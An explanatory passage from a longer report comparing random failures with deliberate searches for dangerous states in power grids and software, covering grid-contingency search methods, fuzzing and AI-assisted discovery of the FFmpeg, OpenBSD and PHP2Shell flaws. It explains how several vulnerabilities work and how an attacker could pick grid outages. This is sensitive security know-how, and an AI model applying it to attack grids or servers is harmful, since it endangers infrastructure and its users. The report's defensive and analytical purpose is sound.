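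The number of links a node has is therefore only a proxy for how much damage its loss would do. In the Abilene-like network, the worst routers to lose are core routers with few links, so an attacker who targeted the best-connected routers would hit the edge of the network, where losses do less damage. The size of a neural network's weights was a similarly unreliable guide to damage.

The two papers used different maps, so they contradict each other less directly. Each node on Albert and colleagues' map is an autonomous system, a whole network under one operator, while Doyle and colleagues studied individual routers. The criticism doesn't overturn the path-length calculation, but we can learn little from that calculation about equipment failures or how much traffic gets through.

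Doyle and colleagues agree that the Internet is fragile, but they attribute the fragility to its protocols. These route traffic around a component that stops responding, whether a fault or an attacker disabled it, but give much less protection against a component that keeps running and misbehaves, as in worms, spam and denial-of-service attacks. A simulation that only removes nodes can't find states in which components misbehave.

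### Losing two lines at once

When a power grid loses a line, the power that line carried moves at once to other lines and may overload them, which can begin a cascade. Operators guard against this with the *N-1 rule*, which requires a grid of N elements to keep working after the loss of any one. The simultaneous loss of k elements is an *N-k contingency*.

Testing the loss of each component on its own takes one simulation per component, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more components are lost together. A widely used model of the Polish grid has 2,896 lines and transformers, which form 4.2 million pairs and 4 billion triples. At 0.4 seconds per simulation, testing all the pairs would take 19 days and all the triples about 51 years, during which the grid's state would change many times.

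Kaplunovich and Turitsyn (2013), in *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment*, found a way to show that most pairs of line losses are safe without simulating them. Their program first calculates how much each single loss changes the flow on every other line. The effect of a double loss is the sum of the two single effects plus an interaction term, for which the program can calculate an upper bound. If the largest possible total can't push any line past its limit, the pair is safe.

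On a version of the Polish grid with 3,269 lines, two rounds of the method certified 99.9 percent of the 5.3 million line pairs as safe. After two more rounds, 5,750 pairs remained, of which 524 were dangerous, or about one in 10,000 of the original pairs. The method is guaranteed to find every dangerous pair, but only under the simplified equations it uses. A pair counts as dangerous if at least one line would be overloaded, which need not lead to a blackout.

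### Random Chemistry

A search for harmful outages can be faster still if it doesn't have to find all of them. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, used an algorithm that starts with a large harmful set of outages and shrinks it. They counted a blackout as large if it cut off at least 5 percent of demand. On the Polish grid, the steps are:

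1. Pick 80 lines or transformers at random and simulate losing all of them together. Repeat with new sets until one causes a large blackout, which usually takes very few tries.
2. Pick 40 of those 80 at random and simulate losing only those. Try up to 20 different subsets until one still causes a large blackout. If none does, start again.
3. Do the same with subsets of 20, 14, 10, 7 and finally 5.
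4. Test the combinations within the last five, starting with pairs, until one causes a large blackout. This set is minimal, because the blackout would not happen if any one of its elements stayed in service.

The simulator gives the search little more than a yes or no, like the lamp on the machine with 40 switches. But that lamp lit for only one exact combination, whereas a large set of outages usually causes a blackout if it contains *any* dangerous combination. One simulation of 80 outages therefore tests 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples at once. Given how many dangerous combinations this grid has, a set of that size contains on average about 0.4 dangerous pairs and 1.3 minimal dangerous triples.

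Shrinking the set from 80 elements to five also takes few simulations, 16 or 17 on average, because a random half keeps both members of a given pair about one time in four, and the later, smaller cuts keep them about half the time. The measured figure, including failed runs, was about 47 simulations per successful run. Testing random pairs would find one of the grid's 540 dangerous pairs about once in 7,800 simulations.

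All this holds only if extra outages rarely make a dangerous combination harmless. Rezaei and colleagues tested this by adding every possible third outage to each of the 540 pairs. In 80 percent of cases, blackout size changed by less than 2 percent.

They also compared Random Chemistry with Monte Carlo sampling, which draws outages at random according to their probabilities. Both methods estimated the average power lost to large blackouts, which was about 50 kilowatts. After a million simulations, the 95 percent confidence interval was 44.5 to 62.8 kilowatts for random sampling and 50.07 to 50.36 for Random Chemistry. Random Chemistry's interval was slightly too low, since its estimate later settled at 50.48, but the error was under 1 percent. Random Chemistry was more than 100 times as fast.

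The two methods differed most on the rarest combinations. Random sampling found 440 of the 540 dangerous pairs but only 41 minimal dangerous triples, while Random Chemistry found all the pairs and 38,212 triples. An attacker could use any one of those triples, but if failures are independent, they account for less than 1 percent of the risk from chance, so an engineer concerned only with accidents could almost ignore them.

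Random outages would hit a dangerous pair more often than the rarity of such pairs suggests. Rezaei and colleagues assume that each line fails about once a year, for an hour on average. Any particular pair would be out at the same time about once in 4,400 years, but at least one of the dangerous pairs would be out about once in eight years. The eight-year figure assumes winter-peak demand all year and operators who do nothing after the first failure. A successful Random Chemistry run takes about 20 seconds on a laptop, although an attacker also needs an accurate model of the grid and a way to disconnect the lines.

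A few lines appear in many of the dangerous combinations. The most important one contributes to 29 percent of the risk, and halving the failure rates of the top three would reduce the total risk by a third. A grid operator can use the same list to decide where to trim trees first.

### The lines that fail in a cascade

Random Chemistry searches for the outages that start a cascade. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) studied which lines fail afterwards. They used 46 snapshots of the grid of the United States and southern Canada from between 2008 and 2013. In each simulated event, they removed three lines at random, let overloaded lines heat up and fail one at a time, and recalculated the flows after each failure.

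A line counted as vulnerable if overloading made it fail in more than 1 in 2,000 events. In an average snapshot of the Texas grid, 48 of 7,637 lines (0.6 percent) were vulnerable, compared with 81 of 20,397 (0.4 percent) in the western grid. In the much larger eastern grid, where cascades were started in one region at a time, each region had between 11 and 130 vulnerable lines. Across all snapshots, 10.8 percent of the connections between substations failed from overload at least once, and a fifth of those accounted for about 85 percent of such failures.

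These figures are shares of lines, not of states, so the figure for Texas does not mean that 0.6 percent of triple outages cause a cascade. The lines that fail in a cascade also need not be the ones that can start it. Still, cascades that cut off at least 300 megawatts tended to start closer to a vulnerable line than smaller ones did, and their three initial outages were closer together. A search could therefore use distance to the vulnerable lines as a rough version of the meter on the switches.

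Yang and colleagues suggest that operators prioritize upgrading the lines that have failed from overload before. They warn that adding capacity to those lines could make other lines vulnerable.

### Generating bad cases for the grid's present state

A list of dangerous outages goes out of date when demand or generation changes. In *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, to propose severe outages for whatever state the grid is in. A second network learns from single outages to predict how severe a combination will be. It selects the diffusion model's training examples and then steers that model toward outages it predicts will be more severe. A full power-flow calculation checks each proposal.

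On a standard test system with 118 buses (the connection points in a grid), the 50 worst proposals averaged about 430 on the researchers' severity scale, compared with 250 for the 50 worst random combinations. For the 200 worst of each, the averages were about 310 and 130. The advantage is clear but much smaller than Random Chemistry's, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

The severity score is also a weak measure of damage. It adds the largest change in flow on any line to the largest voltage deviation, so it can be high even when power moves to a line with plenty of spare capacity. The averages leave out the roughly 13 percent of proposals overall for which the power-flow calculation found no solution, and some of those may be the most serious.

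Mai and colleagues let the operator choose an acceptable chance of missing every severe case. The formula for random errors then gives the number of proposals to check. If each proposal has a 5 percent chance of being severe, checking 59 brings the chance of finding no severe case below 5 percent. The formula covers only that chance, so an operator who finds one severe case may still have missed others.

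### Real outages come in clusters

Most of these comparisons treat random outages as independent or equally likely, but utility records contradict both assumptions. Zhou, Dobson and Wang (2022), in *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs*, studied 19 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a utility in the northwestern United States. Its network has 528 lines and 139,128 possible pairs, of which 1.5 percent share a substation. Of the 392 initial double outages in the first 14 years, 81 percent involved lines that share a substation. A pair of lines that shared a substation was about 270 times as likely to fail together as a pair that did not.

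The clustering was even stronger for triples. Sets of three lines that meet at one substation make up about 0.02 percent of possible triples but 58 percent of the 127 that occurred. One fault in a shared busbar, breaker or protection system can disconnect all the lines at a substation, and one lightning strike can take out two lines on the same tower.

Independent failures would almost never have produced this record. If each of the 528 lines failed at random times, once a year on average, two would fail in the same minute about four times in 14 years.

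Zhou and colleagues used the patterns to list 10,000 likely combinations and tested the list on the last five years of records. The list included 82 percent of the multiple outages that occurred, while a random list of the same size included 10 percent. With 3,000 combinations, the figures were 70 and 4 percent. These lists predict which outages are common but not which are harmful, so an operator still has to simulate each one.

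Clustered outages increase the risk of a blackout if the lines in dangerous combinations also tend to be close together. Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) found in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* that the lines in dangerous pairs were much closer together than those in harmless pairs. This was true in both the Polish model and an artificial grid laid out like that of the western United States.

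Clarfeld and colleagues estimated the effect on risk by giving each line a random strength and counting it as failed when its strength fell below zero. The correlation between two lines' strengths decreased with the distance between the lines. They tried maximum correlations from 0.05 to 0.15 and decay distances from 100 to 300 kilometres.

| Estimate | Polish model | Western US model |
|---|---|---|
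| Risk with the weakest correlation, compared with none | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Risk with the strongest correlation, compared with none | 5.8 times | 4.3 to 4.6 times |
| Share of risk from triples, no correlation | under 1% | 3–5% |
| Share of risk from triples, strongest correlation | about 9% | 16–24% |

These ratios appear as "increases" in the paper's text, so the 149 percent given for the weakest correlation in Poland is an increase of 49 percent. The ranges for the western model reflect uncertainty about how many dangerous triples it contains. Random Chemistry could find only some of them, and it is especially likely to miss triples containing the pairs of lines that appear in the largest number of dangerous triples.

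Even the strongest correlation in the study, 0.15, may be too weak for neighbouring lines. At that value, two lines with no distance between them are out at the same time about eight times as often as independent lines would be. In the Bonneville records, neighbouring lines fail within the same minute about 270 times as often as other pairs. Being out at the same time isn't quite the same as failing within the same minute, but the gap is large enough that the true effect on risk could well exceed a factor of six, at least where dangerous pairs share a substation.

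Clarfeld and colleagues' common causes of failure include local attacks, such as the 2013 shooting that hit 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. This report does not count that shooting as a random error, but it does count storms and faulty relays. These alone make some dangerous combinations of failures much more likely to occur by chance than the product of the separate failure rates suggests.

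### How demand and cost change the danger

The number of dangerous combinations in a grid can change greatly with load. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn also tested the loss of two generators in the Polish model. At normal demand, 89 of the 20,706 generator pairs, or 0.4 percent, were dangerous. Raising all consumption and generation by 5 percent increased the number to 1,473, and raising them by 10 percent increased it to 5,492, more than a quarter of all pairs. At that level, an attacker would gain little by searching for a dangerous pair instead of picking pairs at random.

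Nearly all these new dangers came from one line that was already close to its limit. At 10 percent extra demand, no more than 29 pairs could overload any other line. Thousands of different faults could overload that one line, making it a weak point much like the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf in 2006.

However, higher demand doesn't always increase the danger. Rezaei and colleagues used a program to choose the cheapest generation at each level of demand, subject to the N-1 rule. In a small 73-bus test grid, the risk of very large blackouts was highest at about 70 percent of the standard demand and fell as demand rose further. At moderate demand, the cheapest power stations were far from the customers, so important long-distance lines ran closer to capacity. High demand required more local generation. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn had scaled every generator equally, which is probably why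 they found that the danger only grew with demand.

The program that minimizes cost satisfies the N-1 rule but gives no weight to the loss of two lines. When Rezaei and colleagues instead scaled down the generation plan for the highest demand, the cost rose but the risk of large blackouts fell to practically zero. In this grid, minimizing cost led toward states where a double outage does more damage.

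The comparison shows how a rule that protects against single failures can let an optimizer use up the margin that protects against double failures. It doesn't show that a random plan would be safer than the cheapest one, because it compares the cheapest plan with just one cautious plan. That plan works at the highest demand, so it leaves a lot of margin when demand is lower.

### What the simulations can establish

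Within a model, researchers can compare chance with search almost conclusively. An exhaustive check confirmed that the Polish model has exactly 540 dangerous pairs, so their rarity is known exactly rather than estimated. Few other systems allow such a check. How well the result applies to the real grid depends on the data and physics in the simulator.

Some of the data were generated or inferred rather than measured. Failure rates for the Polish lines are not public, so Rezaei and colleagues drew them at random to match another test system. Clarfeld and colleagues inferred the positions of the lines from a drawing of the network. The North American snapshots came from the grid's regulatory filings, and the simulated cascades matched historical records in the number of lines that failed. That match supports the estimates of cascade size but doesn't confirm that the model identifies the right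 lines.

The simulator used in Random Chemistry calculates flows with linear equations and leaves out voltage collapse, unstable oscillations and hidden faults in protective equipment. It therefore could not have reproduced the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which spread through rising voltage. Such omissions can hide dangerous combinations from both defenders and attackers, while other errors can make a harmless combination look dangerous.

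All the searches described here also work by removing equipment, so even a complete list of outages would not include the switching action at Landesbergen that set off the 2006 cascade. A simulation that included this action would still have shown no cascade if it had used the limit from E.ON Netz's table.

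## Software in use: flaws that testing missed and accidents that chance found

Grid operators look for dangerous outages in a simulator, which always omits something about the real grid. Software testers can search the real program, running it millions of times without disrupting a service people rely on. A program's input is part of its state, so an ordinary video player can enter a vulnerable state by opening one very odd file.

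### What fuzzers can reach

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The simplest version uses random bytes, which works well when many inputs cause a crash but poorly when the crash depends on one exact value. Suppose a program fails only when a 32-bit number in the input has one particular value. Random bytes match that value one time in 4.3 billion, so a machine that runs 1,000 tests a second needs about 50 days on average to trigger the failure.

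Modern fuzzers such as AFL use feedback. AFL records which branches of the code each input runs, keeps any input that runs a new branch, and tests altered copies of it. If the program compares the 32-bit number one byte at a time, with a branch after each byte, each correct byte makes the program run a new branch. The fuzzer can then find the whole number in about a thousand tries at the right place in the file, much like the searcher who had a lamp for each panel of switches. If the program compares all 32 bits at once, a partly correct number runs no new branch, so the fuzzer can't tell that it is getting closer. Some fuzzers get around this by recording the values the program compares and copying them into the input.

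A guided fuzzer is an optimizer that scores itself by how much code it has reached. When millions of automated tests miss a flaw, this shows the limits of a weak search that uses code coverage as a proxy for danger, though random testing would usually have done worse.

### A frame with 65,536 slices

FFmpeg is a library for encoding and decoding video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. Researchers have fuzzed it heavily, and some have written whole papers on fuzzing media libraries. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that this testing missed for 16 years, until Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it.

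In the H.264 video format, a frame consists of slices, and each slice is a run of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When the decoder smooths the border between two blocks, it sometimes needs to know whether they belong to the same slice. It looks this up in a table that holds a slice number for every position in the frame. The flaw works as follows:

1. Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit.
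2. Before decoding, the program fills the table with the number 65,535 as a marker for "no slice here yet".
3. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one gets the number 65,535, the same as the marker.
4. When the decoder compares a block in that slice with an empty position beside it, the two numbers match, and the decoder treats a neighbour that doesn't exist as real.
5. The decoder then writes outside its own area of memory, and the program crashes.

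Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, and random damage to a file is very unlikely to raise that number to 65,536. Even if each valid slice had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another, a frame would reach that many about once in 10^286 tries.

Guided fuzzers also got little feedback to steer them toward the flaw. AFL records roughly how many times each branch runs, but its top category is 128 times or more, so it doesn't register progress from 128 slices to 60,000. Copying the number 65,535 into the file doesn't help, because the decoder gets the slice number by counting. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, but those runs are evidence only about files like the ones tested.

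Anthropic's team gave Mythos Preview the program, its source code and a short prompt to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the source files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then each took a file, looked for possible flaws and ran the program to check them. A reader who notices that a 16-bit table takes its numbers from an uncapped 32-bit counter can work out which input will cause the collision, instead of hitting it by luck. Human reviewers had access to the same code but missed the flaw, even though the marker dates from 2003 and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Finding it took patient reading as well as access to the code.

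Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical. It lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and they think it would be hard to do anything worse with it than cause a crash. So although the flaw is strong evidence that search reaches states that testing misses, it is weak evidence about how much damage those states can do.

### A number that comes both before and after

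The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The crash happens only if a report's starting number meets two conditions. It must be at or before the start of the only gap, so that OpenBSD deletes this gap from its list. It must also be after the highest byte reported so far, so that OpenBSD tries to attach a new gap to the end of the now-empty list. The gap lies before the highest reported byte, so it seems no number could meet both conditions.

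But the numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero, like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by the shorter way round. Suppose the gap starts at 3 o'clock and the highest reported byte is at 4. Then 9:30 counts as both before 3 and after 4, because the shorter way from 9:30 to 3 is five and a half hours forward, and so is the shorter way from 4 to 9:30. Genuine numbers lie close together, so they never cause this confusion. But OpenBSD did not check the start of the reported range, so an attacker could set it to a number roughly 2^31 away, about halfway round.

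A single transmission error could produce that number, because flipping the top bit of a 32-bit number changes it by exactly 2^31. But every TCP packet carries a checksum that catches any single flipped bit, and the receiver discards the packet before the faulty code runs. The checksum protects almost perfectly against random errors here, but it does not stop an attacker, who calculates the correct checksum for the false number.

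Anthropic's team ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, a thousand runs would find it once on average, and another thousand could easily miss it. The work on FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

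Success also depends heavily on the searcher. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects that a service called OSS-Fuzz already fuzzes continually. Claude Opus 4.6 caused a few hundred crashes, only one of which reached the third of five severity levels. Mythos Preview took complete control of the program's execution in ten cases, which is still only about one entry point in 700.

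### How far to trust the reports

A model that looks for flaws can report some that don't exist. Anthropic hired security professionals to check reports by hand, and on 198 of them the professionals gave the same severity rating as the model 89 percent of the time and were within one level 98 percent of the time. This agreement is reassuring because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for checking first, and the optimizer's curse would make overrating most likely among those. The agreement is not evidence of how many flaws the model missed, and a severity rating describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, which may be far from what anyone ever does with it.

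Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, gives a less enthusiastic account in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Curl transfers data over networks and has more than 20 billion installations. In May 2026 Stenberg received a report of a Mythos scan of curl's code, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team concluded that only one was a real vulnerability, and that its severity was low. Of the other four, three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty lesser bugs, almost all of them real.

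Several differences help reconcile these results. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, where an automatic tool can confirm that the program accessed the wrong memory. The curl scan found no memory errors, so its five claims rested on judgment about what the program ought to do. It was also a single scan, while OpenBSD had a thousand runs. Other AI tools had already examined curl, and over the previous eight to ten months their findings had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, including those for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

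Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than those tools and called the excitement about it mainly marketing. But he considers AI tools in general far better at finding security flaws than traditional code analysers, and he warns that projects that don't use them leave flaws for attackers to find. In his experience, AI tools find new examples of familiar kinds of mistake but have not yet found a new kind.

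### PHP and the two-year wait

PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The first occurs when PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of internal data. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), PHP then jumps straight to its clean-up code, which treats the data as finished and acts on whatever bytes are there. In the second, a fatal error leaves PHP with references to memory it has already released, and a later request may use them.

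Programs run out of memory in everyday use, so PHP servers have probably ended up with half-built data by accident many times. Taking over a server also requires a request that puts the right bytes in the right place, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said the flaws had been there for decades and that exploiting them took a chain of steps at the edge of what people could manage unaided.

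A developer working for the PHP project noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). Nobody had found a way to attack it, each proposed repair had drawbacks, and the work stalled. The security firm Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. By 11 August one of its researchers had found a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI's researchers did so the same day (dates from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, 2026). Waiting was a poor response to a flaw that somebody could search for, though it would have been defensible if only chance could trigger it.

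The defenders searched first but nearly lost their lead before anyone could use it. Details leaked on 20 October, Calif mistakenly published a video of working attacks, and one supplier released its repaired version early, which let attackers compare the old and new code. Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the first known attack came on 17 October, four days before the fix. That was before the leak, so the attackers had either searched for the flaws themselves or heard about them from somebody involved.

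Publishing the flaws certainly helped attackers, so there is some merit to the objection in Tom's Hardware that without AI the flaws might never have become exploitable. But the maintainers could not have kept everyone else from running the same search, which was getting cheaper.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the flaws were a real emergency or the security industry overreacted. About three weeks after the fix, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of break-ins had come to light, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. To take control of a server, an attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP it runs, which probably limited the break-ins. In one campaign, though, attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw and took full control of 25 systems, some in a network affiliated with the US government.

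### A coincidence that heavy traffic made common

Chance needed no help with AT&T's telephone network. In January 1990 a processor in one of its switches failed. Bellovin (2010), in *Risks of Computers*, describes what followed:

- The switch took itself out of service, recovered, and announced to its neighbours that it was back.
- The announcement triggered a bug in the neighbours' processors. If one of them then received two call attempts within a hundredth of a second, it crashed and handed over to its backup.
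- If the backup also received two calls that close together, it crashed too.
- When those processors restarted, they announced their own return, and the fault passed to their neighbours in turn.

The cause was a single misplaced "break", an instruction that makes a program leave a block of code early. Nobody chose the timing of the calls, so these were random errors.

How often the coincidence happened depended on the traffic. If calls arrive independently, a switch that gets one call a minute will get two within a hundredth of a second about once every four days. At one call a second, this happens about every 100 seconds, and at 100 calls a second, about 63 times a second. In light traffic, ten times as many calls make the coincidence a hundred times as frequent. A test bench with a few calls a minute could therefore run for days without triggering the bug, while a busy switch would trigger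 it almost as soon as its neighbour came back.

The backups gave little protection because they had the same bug and received the same traffic. Bellovin tells a similar story about the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. When the main server for the grid's alarms failed, the alarm program moved to the backup with its data, and the backup crashed too.

If anything looks wrong with a call, a phone switch normally drops it. The caller tries again, and by then so much has changed inside the switch that the second attempt nearly always works. This method relies on bad states being rare. It failed in 1990 because the traffic that had caused the first crash was still arriving during the retry. It also fails against an attacker, who can send the same harmful message again after every restart.

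Testing can miss even flaws that are not especially rare. The space shuttle's first launch was delayed because, after a change to one routine, the backup computer had a one-in-67 chance at each start of failing to synchronize with the four main computers. If the starts were independent, a test of 20 starts would have missed the problem 74 percent of the time.

### What the records leave out

These cases show that searches find flaws that years of testing missed, and that accidents also trigger some very damaging ones. The cases aren't enough to calculate the ratio of flaws found by searching to flaws triggered by accident, because nobody knows how many flaws remain or how often random errors hit them.

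Counts of published flaws mostly measure how hard people are looking, since they can rise much faster than software becomes more faulty. According to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*, the US National Vulnerability Database added more than 17,000 flaws a month in October and November 2026, about four times the average for 2025.

The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If the searches find m and n flaws, with k in common, the total is about m × n / k. For example, if they find 20 and 10 flaws with 5 in common, the total is about 40. Together they have found 25, so about 15 remain. The estimate is too low when both searches tend to find the same easy flaws. Calif and OpenAI found the same fault in PHP on the same day, but this was weak evidence that few others remained, because both were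 using OpenAI's technology and their searches were hardly independent. On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical (Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

Accidents go uncounted too. If a random error crashes one process and the server restarts it, most operators will never ask why. The AT&T outage is on record because it spread, so a list of famous accidents makes accidents look larger and rarer than they are. Attacks can be just as hard to notice. One variant of PHP2Shell sends the contents of a server's memory back to the attacker inside a cookie. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that nobody can prove that nothing was read on an exposed server.

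Published successes are also a selected sample. People announce it when a thousand runs find a 27-year-old flaw, but usually not when the runs find nothing. The curl case is useful partly because curl's developer wrote up a disappointing result.

### Using the search to remove the flaws

Maintainers can run all of these searches on their own code. Carlini and colleagues recall that early fuzzers raised similar worries. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, but defenders now depend on them. The team expects that language models will eventually favour defenders too, after a transition that could be difficult.

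One reason for the rough transition is that finding a flaw takes less time than repairing it. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. By 22 May, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. Maintainers also have to sort good reports from bad. PHP's team dealt with more than 100 that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Repairs can also add new flaws, just as a rewrite of FFmpeg made a harmless oddity dangerous.

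A software fix protects only the copies that receive it. IPinfo tracked 87,865 websites that did not yet show a fixed version of PHP the day after its release. On five networks where the hosting company installs updates, 96 percent showed a fixed version within two days. On four cloud networks where each server's owner must install them, the figure was 13 percent, rising to 23 percent two weeks later. Some servers can install a fix without changing the version number, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Releasing the fix put the remaining unfixed servers at greater risk, because attackers could use it to locate the flaw.

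Developers can also prevent dangerous states without finding them first. The Mythos report on curl attributes the absence of memory errors partly to limits throughout the code, including an explicit maximum for every number that curl reads from its input. FFmpeg's slice counter had no such limit. A check that rejected any frame with more than 65,535 slices would have made the collision impossible.
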